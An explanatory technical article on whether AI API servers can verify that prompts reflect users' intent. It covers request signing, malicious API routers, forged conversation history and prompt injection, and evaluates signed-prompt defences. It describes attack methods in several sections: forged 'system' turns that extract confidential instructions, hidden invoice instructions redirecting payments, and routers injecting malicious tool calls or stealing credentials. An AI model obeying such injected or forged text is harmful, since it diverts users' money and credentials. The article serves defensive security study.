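# Whether AI API servers can verify that a prompt reflects the user's intent: request signing, client attestation and their limits

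## How a prompt travels from a person to an AI server

An AI API server accepts text over the internet, runs a language model on it and sends back the result. API stands for application programming interface, the agreed format in which one program makes requests of another. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run most of the well-known servers. The text the server receives, called the prompt, contains what the person typed and whatever else the program on their side added to the request, such as standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, files and the output of tools. The model may respond to the prompt by answering a question, deleting a folder or moving money, so it matters whether the prompt is what the person wanted to send. The server has little besides the request itself with which to check this.

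The server can only partly check whether a prompt reflects the user's intent. It can verify facts about bytes, keys, software and approvals, such as that nobody has altered a message since a particular key signed it, or that someone pressed a button to confirm it. It can only estimate what the person meant. Engineers disagree about what should count as intent, and nobody can observe the wish behind a request, so the practical target is expressed intent, which is what the user asked for in words or by an explicit choice.

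Suppose a user types "Pay the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing" into an assistant that can make bank payments, but the server receives "Pay the £780 invoice from Hill Plumbing", or the same £180 with another firm's name. The server can't detect either change from the grammar or format of the request.

### The route of one request

The program that builds the request and sends it is the client. It might be a phone app, a web page or a command-line tool. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how one such client works: OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. (An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop and carries out the actions the model asks for.)

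Codex adds other material before the user's typed sentence when it builds a request. It starts with a block of instructions, which comes from a file named in the user's settings or, failing that, from text that ships with the program. It then adds a list of the tools that the model may call. Next it adds several messages: a description of the permissions under which commands run, any extra instructions from the settings file, further "user instructions" that Codex collects from several places, and a note of the current folder. The user's sentence goes last. Each message has a role, a label such as "developer" or "user" that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Codex, as the client, assigns these labels, and it labels the note about the current folder "user" although no user wrote it, so a "user" label is not evidence that a person typed the message.

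The operating system carries the keystrokes to the app and the finished request from the app to the network. The client attaches a bearer credential, often an API key, which gives access to whoever presents it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses, protects the connection to whatever server address the client is configured to use. Codex can connect to any server that accepts its request format, and many people point their clients at an intermediary (a router, proxy or gateway) that receives the request in readable form and passes it on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the router ends the client's encrypted session, picks an account with the model provider from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The provider sees the router's credential, and nothing in the ordinary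 request ties it to the person at the keyboard.

The server arranges the pieces of the request into one sequence and converts it into tokens, the integers that represent fragments of text inside a model. According to Bolin, a Codex sequence begins with a system message, tools and instructions, and OpenAI's server controls the content of only the system message. The client determines the tools, the instructions and everything that follows. If the model then issues a tool call to read a file, the client reads it, appends the contents and sends the whole input again. A single turn can include hundreds of such tool calls, and the person may have written only one line of the first request.

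Clients normally resend the whole conversation with each request, because a stateless API keeps no record of it between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains this and adds that developers may include "assistant" messages that its model, Claude, never produced. Anthropic also has a trial feature in which the API stores the conversation and the client sends only what is new, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI's API lets a client refer back to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use that option, partly because some customers do not allow OpenAI to retain their data.

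Under the stateless design, whoever controls the client can alter earlier turns of the conversation as well as the current one. An attacker could leave the user's message about the £180 unchanged and insert an earlier turn in which the user appears to confirm Hill Plumbing's new bank details.

Models act on forged conversation history. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins used by over 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins, on 8,000 of the sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether it had been altered. The researchers then asked chatbots on 300 live sites to reveal their confidential instructions. A plain request worked 1% of the time, compared with 56% when the history included a forged message labeled "system" and 55% when the forged message was labeled "assistant". In that experiment the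 visitor forged the history to attack the website, but the server would receive the same kind of request if malware forged it to attack the visitor.

### Where the sentence can change

£180 could be changed to £780, or Hill Plumbing to another name, at any of seven points, from the network connection back to the person.

The network is the least promising place for an attacker. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined where a criminal could corrupt the code that an AI service writes for a programmer. They judged tampering in transit very hard because of encryption.

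TLS protects each connection separately, so an intermediary that ends one connection and opens the next can read and change the prompt. For *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays and compared the results with the official services. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. These relays may have added text to the prompts or overstated the token counts, and customers cannot tell which because they cannot see what is sent upstream. The same study confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses to harmless coding requests. However, a measurement of 428 routers, cited in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), found nine that injected malicious tool calls into responses and 18 that abused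 credentials passing through them. These figures mostly concern responses. Neither study measured how often intermediaries alter prompts, although doing so requires the same access as altering responses.

A program with a copied API key or a stolen password can send its own requests without going through the user's app, and the server will accept the credentials as valid. Ryu and colleagues used account access to edit ChatGPT's "custom instructions", text that the service adds to every prompt the account sends. When they tested this in June 2025, the change triggered no notification. In cross-site request forgery, the attacker doesn't need the credential, because a malicious web page makes a browser that is already logged in send a request the attacker chose. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a version of this attack that plants a false entry in an assistant's long-term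 memory. For example, a false note about Hill Plumbing's account number could stay there for weeks, until a prompt the user really did write causes the assistant to use it.

A modified app can also change a prompt before sending it. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) considers phone apps repackaged to append hidden directives, and code libraries that rewrite what the user entered. In both cases, the server gets a well-formed, authenticated request that doesn't show which words the user wrote and which the client added. Schwarz argues from the architecture and ran no experiment on this point, but counterfeit clients exist. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) documents a browser extension called "Perplexity Search" that sent each typed prompt to a stranger's server, then redirected the browser to the real Perplexity, an AI search service, so users got the answers they expected. The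 extension copied prompts without changing them, but a redirect can also carry an altered prompt.

A genuine app can also send altered text. In a web chat, the prompt box is usually part of the page, where browser extensions can reach it. SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* reports a demonstration by the security firm LayerX in which extensions with no special permissions put prompts into the box, and the authentic page sent them. People seem unlikely to catch the results. Ryu and colleagues built an extension of this kind that steered ChatGPT towards insecure code, and 10 of 13 participants, who had experience in programming and security, missed the planted flaws. The study was small, though, and tested whether people notice bad output rather than a changed prompt. Prompts can also be planted without an extension. Microsoft's *AI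 recommendation poisoning* (2026) describes links with a prompt written into the address, which the assistant processes as soon as the user clicks.

All of these programs run on the operating system. An attacker who controls it can change the keystrokes before the app receives them and still display "£180" on the screen. A confirmation box on the same machine doesn't help, because the operating system draws that too.

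In the last case, the user is deceived. A fraudster emails an invoice on Hill Plumbing's letterhead with a different account number, and the user copies the details into the assistant and approves the payment. All the software works as it should. Microsoft's one-click links partly fit this case too, because a real person clicks the link, although someone else chose the words.

A compromised client is a device or app in which an attacker can alter what is sent, use the stored keys, or both. The server provably cannot detect some of the forgeries that such a client can send.

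### Six questions about a request

Much of the evidence about where a request came from exists only briefly, and only on the user's device. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, a draft on internet standards by engineers at Huawei, point out that which app started a request, whether it was running unattended and whether the user was there and consenting are facts that a system can typically check only at the device. Once the request has entered the network, nobody can reconstruct them. Some component near the person has to collect the evidence and send it along in a form that an intermediary cannot quietly rewrite. That evidence can bear on six questions:

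1. Are these the same bytes? If "£180" left the client, did "£180" arrive?
2. Which key signed them? It might be the user's key, a router's or one that nobody has registered.
3. Which software sent them? The request could come from the real assistant or from a copy with extra code.
4. Was a person there? Someone may have touched a sensor, or a program may have acted alone at 3 a.m.
5. What did that person approve? The amount and payee on the screen may or may not match those in the request.
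6. What did they mean? Hill Plumbing may have sent two invoices for £180.

Verifying one step does not verify the next. An unaltered request may be signed with a stolen key. The right key may be used by the wrong program, the right program may run with nobody present, and a person who is present may have approved a screen that did not match the request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes one of these gaps. Kodathala's earlier system could establish who was speaking to an agent and which actions the rules allowed, but not whether the human had approved the exact action the agent was about to take.

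Systems built to answer the first five questions use a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length value computed from a text. Changing one digit of the invoice produces a completely different hash, and finding two texts with the same hash is infeasible.

A shared-key code, usually an HMAC, is a value computed from the message and a secret that the sender and receiver both hold. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the two values match. Since either party could have produced the code, an outsider cannot tell from it which of them did.

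A digital signature removes that ambiguity by using two keys. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. Request signing means attaching either a shared-key code or a digital signature to a request.

A nonce is a value that a system accepts only once. If a signed message includes a nonce, an attacker who records "Pay the £180 invoice" cannot send it again to trigger a second payment.

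Secure hardware is a chip or processor mode that holds keys and runs code separately from the main operating system. Malware on the machine should not be able to copy the keys, but it may still be able to use them to sign data.

### Forged prompts and prompt injection

A prompt is forged when it contains text presented to the server as the user's that the user did not write or choose. All the altered versions of the invoice sentence are forgeries in this sense, and so is the invented turn from ten minutes ago.

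Prompt injection leaves the user's words intact, but the model treats other material in the same prompt as an instruction from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. In the invoice case, "Pay the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing" arrives exactly as typed, but the attached PDF contains a line in white type that gives another account to pay. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, whereas a language model predicts the next token from a single sequence containing both, so it has no firm boundary between the user's instruction and the text of the PDF.

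The two attacks require different checks. If the user's device signs the typed sentence before anyone alters it, with a key the attacker cannot use, the server can detect the forgery. In the injection case, the signature is valid because the user did type the sentence. Signing the PDF as well would not reveal the injection, because the PDF is the same file the user attached.

Researchers use these terms more loosely. Kaya and colleagues class their forged conversation histories as "direct" prompt injection because the text comes from whoever is using the chatbot, and they reserve "indirect" for instructions hidden in outside material such as product reviews. An attack can also change category over time. If hidden text on a web page causes an assistant to save a false preference in its memory, the attack is injection when it happens, but a week later the same text appears as something the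 user supposedly asked for.

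## What signing a request proves, and what it leaves open

An AI API server usually decides whether to accept a request by checking its API key, a long random string. The client sends the key in a header, one of the labelled lines before the body of a web request. The server looks up the key's account and processes the body. The key is the same whether the body asks for a payment of £180 or £780, so the server can use it to identify which account to bill, but not to detect whether anyone changed the text.

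The key is a bearer credential, so it doesn't show who sent the request either. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) describe deliberately leaking one of their own OpenAI keys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, they posted it on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share API access. Other people then used it to process 100 million tokens.

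TLS detects changes to the text within a connection, but not those that an intermediary makes between two connections. Routers are one such intermediary. *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), the internet standard for signing web requests, mentions others, such as equipment that inspects a client's outgoing traffic and gateways that receive requests on an application's behalf. Stricter certificate checks don't help against a router, because they only confirm that the client has reached the router it was configured to use.

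### Signing the invoice request

The client can sign the request, and the provider can check that signature after the request has passed through all of these connections. RFC 9421 sets out how to do this for HTTP, the format apps and web servers use to exchange messages.

Before signing a request, the client has to settle on its exact bytes. AI APIs mostly use JSON, a text format that can represent the same content in different ways. The pound sign can appear as "£" or as the code \u00a3, for example, and spaces between fields are optional. Programs read these versions identically, but their bytes and hashes differ. The client therefore writes out the body once, then signs and sends those bytes.

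Next it hashes the body, commonly with SHA-256, and puts the result in a header named Content-Digest. This step is necessary because an RFC 9421 signature directly covers only headers and a few other parts of a message, so it can cover the body only through its hash.

The client then lists the parts that the signature will cover. A sensible list for the invoice is the method (POST, which submits data), the server's name, the path on that server and the Content-Digest header. Including the server's name stops an attacker from presenting the same signed request to a different service that recognises the key. The client adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a nonce and an identifier for the key. All of this goes into a short text called the signature base, which might look like this, with the hash omitted:

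```
"@method": POST
"@authority": ai.example
"@path": /v1/messages
"content-digest": sha-256=:...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest");created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
  nonce="k7Qp2x";keyid="laptop-1"
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds since 1970, one minute apart. The last entry is a single line in practice. The client signs this text with its private key and sends the signature and the list of covered parts in two more headers.

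The server rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and checks the signature against it with the public key registered as "laptop-1". The standard gives each covered part a normal form, so the rebuilt text stays the same and the signature remains valid if a proxy reorders headers or converts the request to another version of HTTP. Any change to the body, even different compression by an intermediary, changes the digest and breaks the signature.

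Before accepting a request with a valid signature, the server must also hash the body and compare the result with Content-Digest. Otherwise, an attacker can change £180 to £780 in the body, keep the old header and still pass the signature check, because the signature covers the header, not the body. The server must also check that the request hasn't expired, that the nonce is new and that the signature covers every part the server requires. Finally, it must check that the key belongs to the expected signer, because an attacker can add a second valid signature made with their own key.

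An attacker can also forge a signature if the server takes the choice of algorithm from the request, as Backman and colleagues describe. Suppose the server expects an RSA signature, a common public-key type, and holds the user's public RSA key. The attacker labels the request as using HMAC, the shared-key method, and computes the code with the public key as the secret. If the server then uses the same public key in its HMAC check, the codes match. The server can prevent this by fixing the algorithm for each key beforehand.

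Engineers can also lose the protection without noticing. A signed request is still valid HTTP if the server ignores the signature, so requests keep working after someone disables the check while debugging. Tests that send only valid signatures pass whether or not the check is on, so Backman and colleagues recommend sending invalid ones too. They also warn that an attacker can repeatedly corrupt signatures until the operators, tired of failures, turn the check off.

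### Shared keys and proof-of-possession tokens

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has long required signatures on most requests to its cloud. Backman and colleagues cite its scheme, Signature Version 4, as a precedent for theirs. The client puts the request in a standard form that includes a hash of the body, then computes an HMAC over it. The client derives the HMAC key from the account's secret, and the key is valid for one date, region and service. Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, accepts requests signed this way and also accepts plain API keys.

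Signing has an advantage over an API key, regardless of the request's contents, because the secret is never sent. This matters when software sends a request to the wrong place. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a router that companies run themselves, which let any logged-in user make the router send its provider credentials to a machine the user chose. An API key stolen this way would work until its owner cancelled it, whereas a captured signature works for only one request and a short time.

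Because the signer and verifier share an HMAC key, a gateway that verifies the £180 request, or an intruder who broke into it, could change the amount to £780 and compute a new code. If the user later denied having asked for £780, the server's log would not show whether that was true.

Proof-of-possession tokens address a narrower problem, the theft of access tokens. Many apps reach a user's account through OAuth, a system in which the user grants the app a token instead of handing over a password. An ordinary token is a bearer credential, meaning that anyone who has it can use it. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines DPoP, which ties the token to a key pair that the app holds. With each request, the app sends a small signed proof containing the method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token, so a thief who has the token but not the private key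 can't use it.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body. In *DPoP & resource leaks*, a discussion thread about the design, one contributor describes an attacker who captures a genuine payment request. If the amount and destination account are in the body, the attacker can resend the token and proof with a different body. The server can block this reuse by recording each proof's identifier, but that doesn't stop a router from changing £180 to £780 before it forwards the request for the first time.

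### The exact guarantee

If a request passes all of these checks, someone or something able to use this key signed these bytes for this server. The signing time is less certain, because the client supplies it and could falsify it. To confirm that the signature is fresh, the server can issue a nonce and require the client to sign it.

The guarantee requires a collision-resistant hash and a signature scheme that is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack, the standard definition of security for signatures. Without collision resistance, an attacker could prepare a harmless body and a harmful one with the same digest, have the user sign the harmless one, and then submit the harmful one with that signature. The definition of unforgeability assumes that the attacker has the public key and can have the signer sign any messages the attacker chooses. The scheme is secure if every attacker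 with realistic computing power still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any other message.

A message that the signer did sign is not a forgery, whatever the signer thought it was. The signature scheme therefore offers no protection against an attacker who gets the user's client to sign "Pay the £780 invoice". The server, rather than the scheme, links the key to a person when it registers the key, and an error at that stage affects every later request signed with that key.

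The guarantee also depends on the signing algorithm. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which both plan to move their systems to by the first half of 2027. However, none of the public-key algorithms initially registered for RFC 9421 is part of those standards.

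### What 428 routers did

The best evidence on how intermediaries behave comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured 428 routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes how the researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent that ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm. They gave the agent ordinary programming tasks and carried out every tool call that came back. They used software to detect unexpected network connections, file changes and processes, and a separate analysis agent to classify the suspicious cases. They also planted AWS credentials and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet in the traffic as bait.

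The nine routers that injected malicious tool calls, one paid and eight free, substituted a command or software package that an attacker controlled. Of the 18 that abused credentials, all free, 17 led to use of the AWS credentials and one drained the wallet, which held less than $50. Two of the routers that injected code were set up to avoid discovery. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project and running commands without asking its user.

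Nine of 428 routers is about 2%, but the true number could be higher because of such triggers. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language markets and excluded routers that companies run for their own staff, so the rate can't be generalized to all routers. Users may not know which routers handle their requests, because router operators buy access from one another and the client configures only the first router in the chain. When the researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys, other operators built them into working routes, and 440 sessions of the Codex coding agent passed through them. In 401 sessions, the agent was set to run commands without asking for approval.

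Signing requests would not have stopped any of the attacks that Liu and colleagues counted. The injected code was in the model's reply, which the client's signature doesn't cover. The routers that stole credentials only had to read the traffic, which signing doesn't hide. Liu and colleagues give no rate for altered prompts, the one kind of router attack that request signing addresses.

Another experiment shows how much damage altered prompts could do. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a hostile relay on new-api, a popular open-source router, and tested it with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They focused on altered replies but also had the relay rewrite requests. On the Agent Security Bench, which covers agents in ten occupations, rewriting the request diverted the agent to the attacker's goal in 98.9% of tasks, compared with 89.1%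 for rewriting the reply.

For programming, the order was reversed, and altering replies worked better than altering requests. On real bug fixes from Django, a web framework, altered requests led to a hidden security failure in 55.6% of cases and altered replies in 69.0%. On a larger set of programming exercises, attacks that altered the request never succeeded. When the reply was altered, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the visible tests contained the attacker's flaw. A relay that alters the request depends on the model to write the flawed code, but a relay that alters the reply can insert the flaw itself.

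### Why signatures rarely reach the model provider

Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. They count cloud services such as Bedrock among the routers. The four agent programs they tested, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, did not check the integrity of replies either. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, rewritten in October 2026, still treats provider signatures as a feature yet to ship. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply. The thread closed automatically after 22 hours.

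Routers have legitimate reasons to change a request, but any change would invalidate a signature over the whole body. OpenRouter's *router metadata* lists add-ons that may alter a request or reply, including one that compresses long conversations and others that apply safety rules. Routers also replace the user's credential with their own, so the provider would need to have registered the user's public key separately. A reseller of pooled accounts has little reason to arrange that.

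A few services have tried to make the router trustworthy. Phala's *attested routing* describes a gateway that runs in secure hardware and issues a signed receipt for each completed request. The receipt includes a hash of the body that the client sent, which the client can compare with its own, though Phala cautions that the word "verified" in a receipt doesn't replace checking its signature. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports a small test of a similar design, with distinctive markers placed in the prompt, the reply and the provider credential. The business side of an ordinary gateway had access to all three markers, while the business side of the protected gateway had access to none. Both designs depend on attestation, signed evidence about the software that is running, which raises further questions.

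### Signing the reply and linking it to the request

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies, much as mail servers sign email under the DKIM standard. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool it wants to call, the arguments, the reason it stopped and a nonce from the client. The client would check all this before running anything. They also tested defences that need no help from the provider. The strongest was a filter that blocked unapproved packages and downloads from unapproved sites. It stopped every injected command in a synthetic test, but attackers who knew about it got past it every time by hosting their code on an approved site. The filter checks whether a command looks safe but can't verify that the model wrote it.

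Luo and colleagues built a signing scheme, sign-c, that works in both directions. A small program called a shim sits beside the agent, and a gateway sits in front of the model. The signature on each reply covers the value

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request, c the part of the reply that the agent will act on and H a hash. The function κ reduces a message to a standard form, so that a router can reorder fields or change spacing without breaking the signature. The shim computes the same value from the request it sent and the reply it received, and rejects the reply if the two values differ. It also signs each outgoing request, which the gateway checks before the model runs.

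Choosing what κ should keep is difficult. Signing the exact bytes made the shim reject legitimate replies whenever the router reordered a field, and signing the model's prose did the same whenever the router reformatted it. Luo and colleagues therefore defined κ as the tool calls, their arguments and the reason the model stopped. This suits replies, but a user's request is mostly prose. If κ left out "Pay the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing", the signature would not reveal a change in the amount, so the scheme's optional encryption layer matters more for requests. It seals the whole body between the shim and the gateway, leaving readable only what the router needs, such as the model's name. The encryption exposes any change, but it can't be used with routers that compress or filter the conversation.

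In tests on new-api, sign-c rejected every tampered reply and none of 694 genuine ones. It added a median of about 3 milliseconds to a call that took nearly 18 seconds. The genuine traffic included reordered fields and changed spacing, but the researchers did not test replies that a router had reassembled from a stream or converted from one provider's format to another's. They also ran the signing gateway themselves, so the tests show that the method adds little overhead but not whether a large provider would adopt it.

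A router could delete the signature. The shim can detect this only if it already has a record that the provider signs and of which key the provider uses, and that record must come through a channel the router does not control. People who download their client from the router's operator have no such channel.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed record that the provider attaches to each reply, linking it to the request. The client chooses whether the record covers the whole request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the record also notes which of the chosen fields were absent, so that a router can't add, for example, a list of tools unnoticed when the client sent none. The provider puts the chosen parts into a standard JSON form, adds any nonce from the client and hashes the result. The client does the same with its own copy and compares the hashes.

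If a router has a good reason to alter the request, it signs a receipt that links the hash of the old version to the hash of the new one. The client can follow the chain of receipts and decide whether it trusts each signer. For replies that arrive piece by piece, the provider computes a running hash that starts from the request and takes in each piece in turn:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its number, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Dropping, changing or reordering any piece changes the final value.

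Guan claims only that such a record proves a trusted issuer signed a link between this request and this reply. The provider may still have added a hidden prompt or used a different model from the one it advertised. The record also gives the client information, but it gives the server no new evidence about the user. If a router changed £180 to £780, the client finds out when the reply arrives. That is early enough to stop the payment if the client carries it out, as with most agents, but too late if the provider's own server has already made it.

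Under RFC 9421, a server can similarly sign its response together with parts of the request. The signature can cover the request's body only if the client included a Content-Digest. Backman and colleagues also warn against signing only the request's signature value as a shortcut. An attacker can construct a key under which a different request has the same signature value, send that request instead and pass the server's signed reply back to the original client. The reply would then appear to prove that the server had answered the client's request.

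### Stolen keys, signatures on demand and unsigned fields

A thief who copies a signing key can produce signatures that no server can distinguish from the owner's. AWS credentials are used to sign requests under Signature Version 4, so when the 17 routers in the router study led to the use of the researchers' planted credentials, AWS received correctly signed requests from people who should never have had the keys. Owners can change keys regularly so that a stolen one is useful for less time, or keep them in secure hardware.

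Malware on the user's device may not need to copy the key. If the client signs any text its own software passes to it, malware can supply "Pay the £780 invoice from Hill Plumbing" and the client will sign it. The request then arrives signed with the right key, with a fresh nonce and a matching digest.

A router can change any part of a request that the client did not sign, and the signature will still be valid. For example, if the server reads an unsigned header to select an account or turn on a feature, a router can alter that setting. Backman and colleagues advise signing as much of the message as possible, and suggest that servers remove sensitive unsigned parts before processing the rest.

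Some of the prompt may not be in the signed request. If the provider stores the conversation, the client sends a short reference to it, and the signature covers the reference but not the earlier turns. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a linked file, or any custom instructions or memories that the service adds. A user could sign "Pay the invoice from Hill Plumbing" with an uncompromised key on a clean device, and the model would still receive it along with a false account number that an attacker had planted in the assistant's memory.

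## Signatures attached to pieces of a prompt

A signature over a whole request covers the user's sentence, the attached PDF and the developer's instructions together, so it doesn't show which of them the model should follow. Several engineers have proposed signing the pieces of a prompt separately, mainly to counter prompt injection. A valid signature marks a piece as written by an authorised author. The model may read everything else but should not follow instructions in it.

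Some proposals use ordinary code to check the mark and block any action it doesn't authorise. Others train or instruct the model to respect the mark, so their protection depends on how reliably the model does so.

### Marks that the model has to respect

An early version, *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), used no cryptography and instead proposed replacing sensitive commands with a secret word. A program called an encoder makes the replacement before the model receives the user's request, so "delete this file" becomes "toeowx this file". Suo prompted one model and fine-tuned another to output a working deletion command when the input contained "toeowx", and an invalid command when it contained "delete" or a synonym. An email containing "delete all messages" then has no effect, and its author would need to know and use the secret word to trigger a deletion.

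Suo tested this on a self-made set of deletion requests in several languages, including hints such as "I don't want to see this file anymore". Neither model produced a working deletion command from an unsigned request. The prompted model, GPT-4, also handled every signed request correctly. The fine-tuned model, ChatGLM-6B, correctly handled 86.67% of the direct requests and 73.34% of the multilingual ones. The encoder scored 96.67% on the hints, which matches 29 out of 30, so the test groups were probably small. The attacks were simple unsigned deletion requests, and Suo did not test attempts to discover the secret word or to trick the encoder into signing an attacker's text.

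The secret word protects only the verb. If "qivzon" replaced "pay", a router could still change the amount in "qivzon the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing". It could also reuse the word in its own requests, because the word works like a bearer credential, which is valid for anyone who has it.

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real signatures. The application wraps each piece of the prompt in a pair of tags, called a fence. The opening tag gives the type of content and a rating of trusted, partially trusted or untrusted, and it can also give the source and time. It includes the signature

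σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

where C is the content, M the information in the tag, H the SHA-256 hash and SK a private key that the application holds. A gateway in front of the model checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if any of them fails. The model then receives the fenced text with a set of rules, one of which is to carry out instructions only from trusted fences.

Under Peh's guidance, the developer's instructions are trusted, text from logged-in users is partially trusted and text from the public is untrusted. An assistant following the rule about trusted fences would therefore not carry out a logged-in user's instruction to "Pay the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing". For the assistant to act on it, the application would have to sign the user's words as trusted, and the application would need some other way to know that the user wrote them.

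Peh tested the fences by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurant reviews. Half the reviews contained an injected instruction, such as a fake "system note" asking for a rating of 100. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded (141 of 150 on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini). With fences and the accompanying rules, none of the 300 attacks succeeded. Signing and checking added about 2 milliseconds per request.

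This drop came from the tags and rules, not the signatures. The application had correctly signed each malicious review as untrusted content, so the signatures were valid and gave the gateway no grounds to reject the prompts. Peh did not test the same tags and rules without signatures. The signatures did matter in a separate test of one case, where a review contained a fake closing tag followed by a fake trusted fence. The gateway rejected that prompt because the attacker could not produce a valid signature.

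The 300 attacks all used the same basic trick and nobody adapted them to the defence, so they were not a random sample of possible attacks. Even if they had been, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. Peh calls the result a proof of concept.

Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers designed attacks against each of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model much as a fence does but without a signature. Training a model to give marked instructions more weight reduces the risk but doesn't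 eliminate it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar framework that puts user commands and tool results inside tags. Each tag includes a short hash, such as 7c3d0c6d, computed from details like the text and its origin. The application can reject a piece whose hash is wrong and log the request for investigation. The prompt also includes a separate instruction to treat the tagged text as untrusted.

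Neelou and colleagues compare these hashes to HMAC signing but don't specify a key. Without one, anybody who changes the text can compute a matching hash. The hashes are also only eight hexadecimal characters long, which allows about 4.3 billion values, few enough for a computer to search for a different text with the same hash.

*A2AS* reports no evaluation but works through an example of an invoice attack. A hidden instruction in an invoice makes a company's financial assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The invoice reaches the model unaltered, so the hashes only give investigators a reliable record. Neelou and colleagues rely on other controls to stop the payment, such as barring the assistant from scheduling payments or requiring a person to confirm bank details.

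### Code that blocks the action

A model that obeys an injected instruction still needs other software to carry out the action, and that software can refuse. *Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) proposes that the user's device attach a block to each prompt listing the actions currently permitted. These permissions can depend, for example, on whether the user has entered a password or fingerprint in the last five minutes. The block also contains a public key, which the server compares with a private key it holds for those permissions. After the model responds, the server checks each requested action against the list. If an action isn't permitted, the server refuses it or asks the user for further verification.

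In one of Chan's examples, a user asks for a sandwich recipe, and the recipe page contains an instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. The model follows the instruction, but the server doesn't send the email because the permissions allow reading web pages but not sending mail. Chan describes such scenarios but doesn't test them in experiments, and acknowledges that an injected action within the permissions would go ahead.

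The cryptography in this design is also weak. As Chan describes it, the block contains no signature over the user's sentence, and a public key isn't secret, so someone who had seen a block with broad permissions could copy it onto a different prompt.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign both the text and the permissions. An agent often breaks a request into smaller ones, so that "analyze quarterly sales data" leads to a search for revenue figures in a particular file. In their system, the agent signs the user's original request together with a policy, a list of what the request allows and forbids. Each later prompt carries its own signature, along with the text and signatures of the original request and of the prompt it came from. Its policy can only be narrower:

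new policy = parent's policy ∩ tool's policy ∩ organisation's policy

An action is allowed only if all three policies allow it. Code in front of each tool checks the caller's signature and the policy, and denies the call if either check fails. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that a later prompt can never gain a permission that the original lacked. This follows from the definition, because intersecting sets never adds anything.

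They protect the record of the conversation with a hash chain. After each step, the system computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ r)

where Hₙ is the previous hash, σ the signature on the request that authorised the step and r the result. If an attacker inserts a forged turn, the hashes no longer match, so a chain like this could expose the kind of history that Kaya and colleagues sent to website chatbots. It doesn't help if the assistant really does fetch a malicious web page, because the page then enters the chain as a genuine result.

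Rajagopalan and Rao claim 100% detection with no false positives across six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive. Their paper lists 24 attack variants that they wrote themselves. It doesn't say which model they tested, how many runs they did, or how many harmless requests the false-positive figure is based on. Even if the 24 were a random sample of attacks, blocking all of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

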